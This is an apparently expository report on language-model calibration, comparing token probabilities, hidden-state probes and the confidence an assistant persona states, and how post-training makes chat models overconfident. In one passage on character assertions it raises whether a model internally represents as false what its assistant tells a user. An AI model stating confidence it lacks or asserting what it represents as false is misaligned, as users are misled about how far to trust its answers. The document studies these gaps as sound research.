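# The gap between what a language model's probabilities show and what its persona reports

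## The predictor, the persona and three ways to read what a model knows

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Chat products present the network as a character, usually a helpful assistant, that answers questions and, if asked, says how sure it is. There are at least three ways to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. A user can go by what the character says. A researcher with more access can look up the probability that the network gave to the words of the answer, or examine the numbers inside the network while it produced the answer. These methods often disagree, and many papers now study how much they disagree, why, and which one to trust.

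In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, for example, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba that anyone can download, which city became the UK's first European City of Culture in 1990. The assistant reasoned for a while, answered York, said it was not completely certain, and put its confidence at 85 out of 100. The right answer is Glasgow. A small classifier that the researchers had fitted to the network's internal numbers gave the same reply a 66.5% chance of being right.

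Wider gaps than that are common. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, chat models' average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the average probability they gave to their answers on the same questions. With a 40-point gap, for example, a model's stated confidence could average 90% while the probability it gave to its answers averaged 50%.

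The York reply also shows that a single case can settle little. The classifier came closer to the truth than the assistant did, but it still favoured York. And a wrong answer given with 85% confidence doesn't prove bad judgement, because about one in seven such answers should be expected to be wrong.

### From next-token prediction to a persona

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability goes to "Paris" and a little to each of thousands of alternatives. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. In this report, *predictor* means the trained network that computes these probabilities, regardless of which character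 is speaking in the text.

Developers first train the network to predict a very large collection of documents. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or four more questions in the style of an exam paper. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains that a base model can already play an assistant to some extent if someone gives it a dialogue between a user and an assistant and lets it write the assistant's part. Developers then adjust how the assistant responds through further training, called post-training. They show the network examples of good answers, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that pass a program's checks. The result is a chat model, which many papers call an "instruction-tuned" or "instruct" model.

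A chat model normally receives its text inside a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers for where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. It can also be run without the template, as though it were a base model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* to find out whether the template or the training does more harm to the model's probabilities.

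The *persona* is the character whose words the network produces. In a chat product it is the assistant, and in role-play it might be a pirate or Isaac Newton. Anthropic compares personas to characters in a story, whose beliefs and goals we can discuss as we do Hamlet's, and distinguishes them from the system that generates the story. How well this picture holds after heavy post-training is disputed, but the distinction is useful even to someone who rejects the theory.

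The persona and the predictor are one network, not two parties with separate opinions. The "85" in the York reply was predicted text. The network gave some probability to "85" as the continuation, some to "90" and some to "70", and the program drew one of them. The probability of "85" measures how likely an assistant is to write "85" at this point in the dialogue. Nothing in next-token prediction guarantees that it matches the probability that York is right.

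### Three readings and the access each one needs

**Token probability.** The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

If "Glasgow" consists of the tokens "Glas" and "gow", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the probability of the answer is their product, 0.54. Longer answers have lower probabilities because they have more factors, so many researchers use the geometric mean instead (here the square root of 0.54, about 0.73).

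Multiple-choice questions are simpler. The prompt lists the options and ends with "Answer:", and the researcher compares the probabilities of the letters. Some small decisions remain. For example, "B" and "b" are separate tokens, so Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, kept the more probable form of each letter and divided its probability by the total over all options.

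Another variant shows the model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The researcher takes the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) scales these two probabilities to add up to one. The share for "True" is called P(True). This measure is a hybrid because it is a token probability, but the token is the persona's verdict on an answer rather than the answer itself.

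A token's probability always depends on the prompt, so a claim about an answer's probability means little unless it specifies the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five chat models' answers to four sets of questions and changed only the text that came before each answer. The answers' average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

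**Hidden states.** The network computes in layers, and at every token each layer produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, with 5,120 numbers in each list. A probe is a small classifier that turns such a list into one score, usually by multiplying each number by a weight, adding up the results and squeezing the sum into the range from 0 to 1. To find their weights, Xi and colleagues had the model answer 10,000 trivia questions and graded the answers. Then, without changing the network, they fitted the probe to tell right answers from wrong ones using the hidden state just before the answer begins.

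The probe has thousands of graded answers to learn from, which the persona lacks. *Not One Belief* (2026) cautions that a probe may also learn to do the task on its own instead of revealing what the network encodes. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about correctness, but it doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

**Stated confidence.** The researcher asks the persona how confident it is. The persona may give a number or choose from a list of phrases, which the researcher then converts to numbers. Kumar and colleagues, for example, counted "very certain" as 1.0, "fairly certain" as 0.8, and so on down to zero. But on one of the question sets that Xi and colleagues used, Qwen3-14B gave a usable number in only 72% of its replies.

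Anyone can collect stated confidence from any chat product, because it appears in the text. Token probabilities require either the model's weights or a paid interface that returns them. Some closed models have had such an interface. For example, *I-CALM* (2026) used OpenAI's to obtain the probabilities of option letters from GPT-4o mini. With text alone, one can approximate a token probability by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Hidden states require the weights, which in practice means using an open-weight model or working at the company that owns the closed one.

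Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, many of them small, and applies to the leading closed models only by inference. The developers have done little to supply the missing evidence. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public documentation for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

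### Calibration, and three ways to score it

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) examined a forecasting model that was not calibrated. Events it forecast at 93% happened 70% of the time, and those it forecast at 75% happened 44% of the time.

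Suppose a chat model answers ten questions and gets six right. The persona says "90% sure" every time. The token probability is 0.8 for five of the answers, four of which are right, and 0.4 for the other five, two of which are right.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers by similar confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. The persona's answers all fall into one group, with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so its ECE is 0.30. The token probabilities form two groups, one with confidence and accuracy both at 0.8 and the other with both at 0.4, so their ECE is zero.

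The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. The persona is off by 0.1 six times and by 0.9 four times, which gives (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. The same calculation for the token probabilities gives 0.20.

*AUROC* measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. The persona's scores tie every time, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. For the token probabilities, there are 6 × 4 = 24 possible pairs. The right answer scores higher in 12 of them, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer scores higher in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

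Changing the numbers without changing their order can improve or worsen calibration. If the persona is right only 60% of the time when it says "90%", replacing every "90%" with "60%" corrects the error. Raising token probabilities from 0.8 to 0.99 and from 0.4 to 0.91 can make them overconfident.

| Score for each answer | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona: always 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
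| Persona, rescaled: always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Token probability: 0.8 or 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Token probability, stretched: 0.99 or 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

Rescaling fixes the persona's ECE completely but leaves its AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on which of two scores is higher, and the rescaling rule preserves their order. The persona gave the same number ten times, so no rule for converting that number can recover which four answers were wrong. The rescaled persona also shows a weakness of ECE that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. Always predicting the average accuracy brings ECE close to zero, although such a forecast is useless for deciding which answers to check. The Brier score is harder to improve this way, and the rescaled persona still does worse on it than the token probabilities do.

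This matters for real comparisons because a gap in ECE alone may reflect only a bad scale. For the forecasting model, Sarfati and colleagues found an ECE of 0.093 for its stated confidence and 0.044 for a probe, but the two had practically the same AUROC, about 0.76. The probe was better calibrated but no better at telling good forecasts from bad ones.

Xi and colleagues also used graded answers to rescale Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions. This cut its ECE from 0.178 to 0.013. The probe, which also relied on graded answers, had an ECE of 0.015, so it was no longer better calibrated on those questions. It was still better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.948 against 0.825. The rescaling also worked poorly on other questions. Its ECE averaged 0.274 over three other question sets, while the probe, also fitted only on TriviaQA, stayed below 0.08 on each.

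The token probability came last in that experiment, with an ECE of 0.251 and an AUROC of 0.636. A likely reason is that Xi and colleagues read it after the model had finished reasoning. By then the reasoning has often already named the answer, and the model is close to copying it. Whatever the reason, a number isn't more trustworthy just because it comes from further inside the model.

AUROC can also mislead. When researchers pool the answers to many questions, a method can score well just by separating easy questions from hard ones. A stricter test compares right and wrong answers to the *same* question, and on that test the Qwen3-14B probe scored only 0.65. Its 0.665 for York probably reflects how well the model answers questions of that sort much more than any difference between York and Glasgow.

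### Five gaps that go under one name

The idea that language models know more than they say draws on at least five comparisons, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

*Base against chat calibration* compares two networks using the same reading, usually the token probability. On multiple-choice questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.066 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and 0.167 for the chat version with its template. The persona does not report its confidence in this comparison, so a higher error in the chat model means that the predictor has become worse calibrated.

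*Stated confidence against token probability* compares two outputs of the same network. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 said it was "very certain" that a cavity is something to worry about in one's teeth, though it gave that answer a token probability of only 0.69. They also found the reverse when they asked where "you" met your best friend since kindergarten. GPT-4 chose "school" with a probability of 0.99, then rated its certainty at 0.20. The low rating is defensible, since the question is about a life the model has no record of. The token probability may only reflect which option a test-setter would have in mind.

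The gap in the York example is between *hidden states and stated confidence*. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this gap in the geometry of three small open-weight models. They fitted one probe to predict whether the model would answer correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe picks out a direction in the space of hidden states, and the two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 (identical directions would give 1). This suggests that the stated confidence mostly reflects something other than the model's internal signal about correctness.

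Comparing *hidden states against every output* tests a much stronger claim than comparing them against stated confidence alone. A probe that beats the stated confidence may be finding only what the token probabilities or P(True) would also have shown. A model has hidden knowledge when its hidden states rank right answers above wrong ones better than any score from its outputs does. To establish this, a researcher has to test those other scores and show that they do worse.

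The gap between *what a character asserts and what the model represents as true* need not involve confidence. A chat model asked to speak as Ptolemy will say that the Sun goes round the Earth. Rescaling the model's confidence would not help, because the persona is meant to say something false. The question is whether the hidden states still represent the statement as false while the character asserts it, and whether they also do so when the assistant says something false to a user who expects the truth.

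The gaps can also change independently of each other. *Not One Belief* tracked several of these readings through conversations where the user replies to the first answer, and found that the confidence signals diverged. In Qwen2.5-7B, only the probe moved with the answer the model kept. Anyone arguing that the predictor is more capable than its persona therefore has to specify which reading represents the predictor. They also have to show a difference in ranking, since better numbers on the same ranking could come from a change of scale.

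## What a token probability measures, and why base models are calibrated

A token probability is the predictor's estimate of how likely a passage is to continue with a particular token. It can be far from the probability that a claim is true, although people often treat it as the predictor's own opinion.

Suppose 70% of the writers on a health forum believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, which is false. When someone asks about it, the reply begins with "Yes" 70% of the time and with "No" 30% of the time. Developers train a network to minimise its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If the network gives "Yes" a probability of q, its average loss on these replies is

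−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is about 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A network that gave "Yes" a probability of 0.01, as a good doctor might, would have an average loss of 3.23, and further training would push it back towards the majority view.

Over a hundred questions like this one, the ideal predictor is perfectly calibrated about the forum, because the replies it forecasts at 70% appear 70% of the time. But if the same probabilities are read as confidence that the most probable answer is correct, the predictor's confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 0%.

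Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, built a controlled version of this situation by training small networks on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, a network with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 48.8% of the probability it divided between the two, close to that solution's 50% share of the training text. When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59%, even against every error that could have appeared. Networks of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, though the advantage over random errors was slightly smaller. When consistent errors made up 80% of the text, the networks ranked the false solution above the correct one in 90% of pairs.

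The truth did have some advantage over one consistent false rule, which Krestnikov cannot fully explain. The networks were also tiny and trained on artificial text. Still, a popular misconception is much more like a consistent rule than a random error, so there is little reason to expect next-token training to filter it out.

### What a question-and-answer prompt has to do

Text can also be misleading even when its writers believe nothing false. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) mentions that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely bother to write that a banana is yellow.

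Their main example is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If someone watches every toss and logs the result, "heads" makes up 60% of the log, so an ideal predictor of the log gives it a probability of 0.6. People who haven't seen the toss and want to be right as often as possible should all guess heads, so an ideal predictor of their guesses gives "heads" a probability of 1. Both predictors are perfect, but only the first one's probability matches the coin's true chance of landing heads.

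For a token probability to also be the probability that an answer is right, the prompt has to make the text look as if it was written by someone who knows the answer and reports it, as in the answer key of a quiz. If the answer is "Glasgow" in 70% of the answer-key entries that the network can't distinguish from one another, then 0.7 is both the token's probability and the chance that Glasgow is right. The prompt also has to settle the wording, because otherwise the probability is split between "Glasgow" and "It was Glasgow". Researchers usually put a few solved questions before the real one, which helps with both.

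Even a quiz format may not be enough to get true answers from a model. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common false belief. It tests for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that are likely given the training text. The standard prompt contained ordinary trivia questions with answers, but GPT-3 still said that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, the largest GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant.

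Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces. We would expect this if larger networks are better at predicting what people write, and *Inverse Scaling* (2023) classifies the result as "unwanted imitation".

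Lin and colleagues produced more than half of the final questions by writing drafts and discarding those that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the 58% is weak evidence about ordinary questions. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, which favours small models that give uninformative answers. But larger models also did worse when the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed true and false answers, so evasive replies can't be the whole explanation.

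### Asking a model about its own answers

In an early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated on question answering.

Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues got much better results from Anthropic's base models, which ranged from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). When the answer options were lettered, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, and calibration generally improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. It held up even on TruthfulQA, where larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones. Showing the options before the model answers evidently makes a difference, though Lin and colleagues also tested different models.

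Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model was biased against choosing it. It is easier for a model to rank a few concrete options than to judge whether any of them is right.

Kadavath and colleagues therefore tried to measure that judgement directly, in two ways. One was P(True), which they applied to the model's own answers. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually stayed near 50%. With twenty examples, it became reasonably well calibrated, and on short-answer questions it improved further when the prompt also showed five answers sampled from the model. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than answers in general.

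The other measure is P(IK), for "I know". It predicts whether the model will get a question right before the model has proposed any answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. They added an extra output to the network and trained the whole network to predict the share of answers that were right. On new trivia questions P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. Without further training, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on school maths problems, and it was often badly calibrated outside trivia. P(IK) did rise when the prompt included useful information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, adding a Wikipedia article with the answer raised it from 18% to 78%.

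A high P(IK) might just mean that a question is easy for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size, A and B, trained on different text. On questions only A answered correctly, A's P(IK) averaged 0.463 and B's 0.409. On questions only B answered correctly, A's averaged 0.408 and B's 0.477. So P(IK) carries some information about the particular model, but the differences are small, and much of the score probably reflects how hard the question is.

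Kadavath and colleagues also say that their analysis does not distinguish the truth from what humans say. The two agree on most trivia questions, so good calibration on those questions can't show which one the model is tracking.

### Why predicting text leads to calibration

This kind of training should produce calibrated probabilities because miscalibration raises the loss. If a network assigns 70% probability to a set of answers and only 60% of them are right, its average loss on them is −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3, or about 0.696. Assigning 60% instead would reduce the loss to about 0.673. The network can make this improvement without distinguishing the right answers from the wrong ones, because it only has to lower the probability from 70% to 60% for all of them.

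In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove an exact version of this for yes-or-no predictions. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule for replacing each of its probabilities with another would lower its average loss. If events forecast at v happen with frequency v, then v is already the best forecast for them. If they happen with some other frequency, replacing v with that frequency lowers the loss. This holds for any *proper* loss, meaning one whose average is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability, such as cross-entropy or squared error.

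Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply a similar argument to whole texts. They take every text whose probability under the model exceeds some threshold, multiply those probabilities by a common factor, and rescale all probabilities to add up to one. If the model gives these texts more or less total probability than their share of the training data, a factor slightly below or above one will lower the loss. This checks calibration at only one threshold, which is a weaker property than a low ECE.

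None of this guarantees that a particular network will be calibrated. Training has to reach the point where simple relabelling of the network's probabilities no longer lowers the loss, on new data as well as on the training data. Błasiok and colleagues show that logistic regression can minimise cross-entropy and still be badly calibrated, because it is too rigid to make the necessary correction. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets so closely that low loss on those sets no longer meant low loss on new data. Large language models are more likely to avoid both problems because they are flexible and learn from enormous amounts of text.

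### From tokens to meanings

Calibration on single tokens is enough for multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter, but not when a model can give the same answer as "Glasgow", "It was Glasgow" or "The city was Glasgow". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) try to explain why base models might be calibrated about the meaning of such answers.

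Researchers ask the model the same question 50 times, sampling each answer according to the model's own probabilities. Another language model reduces each answer to its main point and groups those that mean the same thing. For maths, a program can usually do this by comparing the final results. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's *semantic confidence*. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to Glasgow, ten to York and five to Liverpool, the model's answer is Glasgow and its semantic confidence is 0.7. The model is semantically calibrated if, over many questions, answers with a semantic confidence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time.

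Suppose the model is right only 60% of the time when its semantic confidence is 0.7. To correct this, we multiply the probability of every string that means "Glasgow" by about 0.64, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. This lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the average loss by about 0.023, as in the simpler case above. Nakkiran and colleagues consider every correction of this kind whose size depends only on the model's semantic confidence. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such correction would lower its loss.

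Their proof is based on how the loss changes when the weight of the largest group increases slightly. The slope is the difference between confidence and accuracy, here 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. If the slope is zero, the model is calibrated at that level, and because the loss is convex (it curves upwards like a bowl), a larger correction can't lower the loss either.

The argument next assumes that training has already found any correction that is easy for the model to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues call this an informal assumption. They cite a 2024 theorem that supports a weaker version, in which training finds the best network within a family of networks. Real training doesn't guarantee this. The assumption is still fairly modest, because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor.

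A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Glasgow" answers less likely, it may have to change the probability of an opening word such as "The". To do that correctly, it needs to estimate how likely each opening is to lead to "Glasgow". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these estimates are available at every point in the answer, a small circuit added to the model can make this correction. They don't prove that training would find that circuit.

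They combine these steps into the claim they test, that a base model should be semantically calibrated if it can predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone. They call this claim heuristic. It simplifies the theorem, which requires estimates throughout the answer, and assumes that the questions resemble the training text.

### The test on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the open-weight Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for maths problems only, written-out reasoning followed by the answer. They ran more than 650 evaluations.

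Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered briefly or in a sentence. This was true in nearly every case, including for models with under a billion parameters. (Chat models were often overconfident, and *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses base models as the reference for correcting their chat versions.)

When the base models wrote out their reasoning first, they were no longer calibrated but underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts reached a different one, so the semantic confidence stayed well below the accuracy. The theory predicts that calibration can fail here, because a model usually can't predict what answer a long calculation will reach before doing it. The same models were calibrated on the same maths problems when they had to answer at once, so the difficulty of maths alone doesn't explain the failure.

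A further experiment tested that explanation more directly. Nakkiran and colleagues took Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained a small add-on for each to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. The better the add-on did this, the better calibrated the original model tended to be. The add-on did badly on written-out reasoning, where calibration was worse. Unlike the other direct answers, the smallest model's full-sentence answers were also hard to predict and poorly calibrated. The comparison has only 15 points, all from GSM8K, and the correlation fits the theory but doesn't establish that predictability causes calibration.

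Wagner and Abend argue that an instruction prompt leads a model to give its best response, so the probability should concentrate on the most likely answer and exceed the chance that the answer is right. They conclude that people who want the probability of an event should ask the model to state one. Their distinction between the probability of a response and the probability of an event is sound, and the forum example depends on it. But when the base models in this test answered questions directly after five solved examples, the spread of their answers matched their accuracy, much as one would expect from a predictor of answer keys. Their probability did not concentrate in the way Wagner and Abend describe.

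This result does not extend to long texts. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared how uncertain models are about text they generate with how well they predict human text. The gap between the two grows as the generated text gets longer, and it grows about as fast in models with 70 billion parameters as in models with half a billion.

### Why calibration is not knowledge

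A predictor can be calibrated with almost no information about the right answers. If a test has four options per question and each letter is correct equally often, a predictor that always gives each letter a probability of 0.25 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, like that of the rescaled persona in the previous section's ten-question example. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a model that has no information about the language and gives every possible text the same probability passes their calibration check.

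A well-calibrated base model can still give wrong answers. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it should give each date a probability of about 1/365. Almost any date it writes will then be wrong, and the text will look like an ordinary statement of fact. A reader can see the uncertainty only by looking up the probabilities or asking many times. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower limit on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

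Nakkiran and colleagues also found no relation between a base model's accuracy and its calibration error when it answered directly. A weak model can be as well calibrated as a strong one by being less confident. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the two groups measured different things.

A calibrated score does carry information when it varies from one question to the next. For a perfectly calibrated score, the Brier score has a simple form:

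Brier score = a(1 − a) − variance of the confidence

where a is the overall accuracy. This explains the Brier scores in the ten-question example, where accuracy was 0.6 and the first term is therefore 0.24. The rescaled persona's constant 60% has no variance, so its score stays at 0.24. The token probabilities have a variance of 0.04, which brings theirs down to 0.20.

Even then, the theory requires the model only to predict the spread of its own answers, not to know which one is true. A model that can predict it will say Glasgow 70% of the time and York 20% of the time meets the condition, whichever city is right. Nakkiran and colleagues can check the condition without an answer key, since the add-on is trained only on the model's own answers.

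In Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem, a "correct" answer is whatever the data contain after the question. Calibration about the data is therefore calibration about the truth if the data resemble a trivia quiz with a good answer key. But if they resemble the health forum, a perfectly calibrated model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues say that TruthfulQA, with its common misconceptions, falls outside their theory, and they would not be surprised to find models miscalibrated on it. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 might still encode somewhere that knuckle-cracking is harmless, but its calibration would be no evidence of that. To find out, one would have to examine its hidden states or see what it predicts when the prompt resembles a medical textbook.

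## How training a chat model changes its calibration

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published two calibration plots that made the effect of post-training widely known. Both plots used the same part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects and four options per question. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the option letters had an expected calibration error of 0.007, which is close to perfect. After post-training, the error was 0.074, about ten times as high.

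Even the higher figure understates the error in the probability GPT-4 gave its chosen answer, because OpenAI scored all four options together. Suppose the chosen option's probability is 0.15 too high. The other three are then too low by 0.15 in total, and the average error per option is (0.15 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.075. If OpenAI had scored only the chosen answer, as most later studies do, GPT-4's error after post-training would probably have been about 0.15.

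The same training made GPT-4 more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the base version did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the post-trained version did much better. OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained questions from the test. In the health forum example, post-training can move the model from the majority's mistake towards a doctor's answer. A chat model may therefore give the true answer the highest probability more often than the base model does, even if its probabilities are a worse guide to how often its answers are correct.

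### Separating the training from the chat template

Chat models are normally used with a chat template, so either post-training or the template could cause the loss of calibration. To separate the two, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the base and chat versions of six open-weight models on MMLU under three conditions: the base model with a plain prompt, the chat model with the same plain prompt, and the chat model with its usual template.

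| Model | ECE, base | ECE, chat, plain prompt | ECE, chat, template | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat, template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
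| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

On average, post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 percentage points, and the chat template added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with post-training and another 1.1 with the template. The template made calibration worse in all six models, though the difference was tiny in Qwen3 4B. Most of the loss in calibration comes from changes to the network itself, so running a chat model without the template, as if it were a base model, won't undo it.

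The Brier scores show how much this matters in practice. Always stating a model's average accuracy, a, would give a Brier score of a(1 − a). All six base models beat that score. With the template, four of the six chat models do worse than it. Gemma 3 4B, for example, scores 0.416, while always saying "58%" would score 0.243. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but figures this large fit only the confidence in the chosen answer.)

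The template has a larger effect when a researcher asks the model to judge an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each chat model a question with each of its four options separately, and asked how confident it was that the option was correct. They placed the option either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message. Confidence was higher on average when the option was in the assistant's turn, by 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 points when the persona stated a percentage, and 26.8 points when it chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high".

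This extra confidence made calibration worse. Only one option can be right, so the confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answer and 198% to 315% when the assistant did.

The researchers call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that the model implicitly trusts the process that generated its answer. But the model hadn't generated most of these answers. The researchers wrote each of the four options into the assistant's turn, and the model would have chosen at most one. Placing an answer in the assistant's turn seems to be enough to produce the bias. People usually stand by an answer they have just given, and a network that predicts dialogue may continue the assistant's part in the same way. The wording may also contribute, since the question about percentages used "your answer" in one version and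 "the answer" in the other.

The effect also appeared on maths problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options. It appeared in GPT-5.2 as well, where the three differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. This is useful evidence from a recent closed model, but only about the own-answer effect. Measuring the larger loss from post-training requires access to the base model. The result also suggests a simple precaution, which is to paste a chat model's answer into a new user message before asking the model to rate it.

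### Why the loss looks larger on a harder test

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) reports much larger losses of calibration on MMLU-Pro. For seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models, the ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07 in the base versions and between 0.33 and 0.66 in the chat versions. Accuracy rose or fell by three points at most.

Two of these models also appear in the MMLU experiment, so we can compare them across the two tests.

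| Chat model and test | Share of wrong answers | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU-Pro | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The ECE is close to the share of wrong answers in every row. We would expect this from a model that gives its chosen option a probability near 1 on almost every question, because the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is then about equal to its error rate. MMLU-Pro has more options and harder questions, so the same high confidence produces a larger ECE. Hu and colleagues observed this high confidence directly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% before post-training to over 90% after it, with little change in accuracy.

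How much post-training raises expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how often the model is wrong on the test, so a rise of "13 points" or "50 points" isn't a fixed effect. Models also differ a good deal on the same test. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B gets 62% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong, but its ECE there is only 0.19.

Post-training does not always make a model overconfident. When Nakkiran and colleagues had chat models write out their reasoning, the models were underconfident on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and overconfident on a harder set.

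### Four proposed causes

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. This step uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, which favours calibrated probabilities, but it can still harm calibration because it uses far fewer examples and normally gives only one answer to each question. Once the network can reproduce that answer, the loss on the examples is lowest when the answer's probability is 1, even if the network should be less certain about similar new questions.

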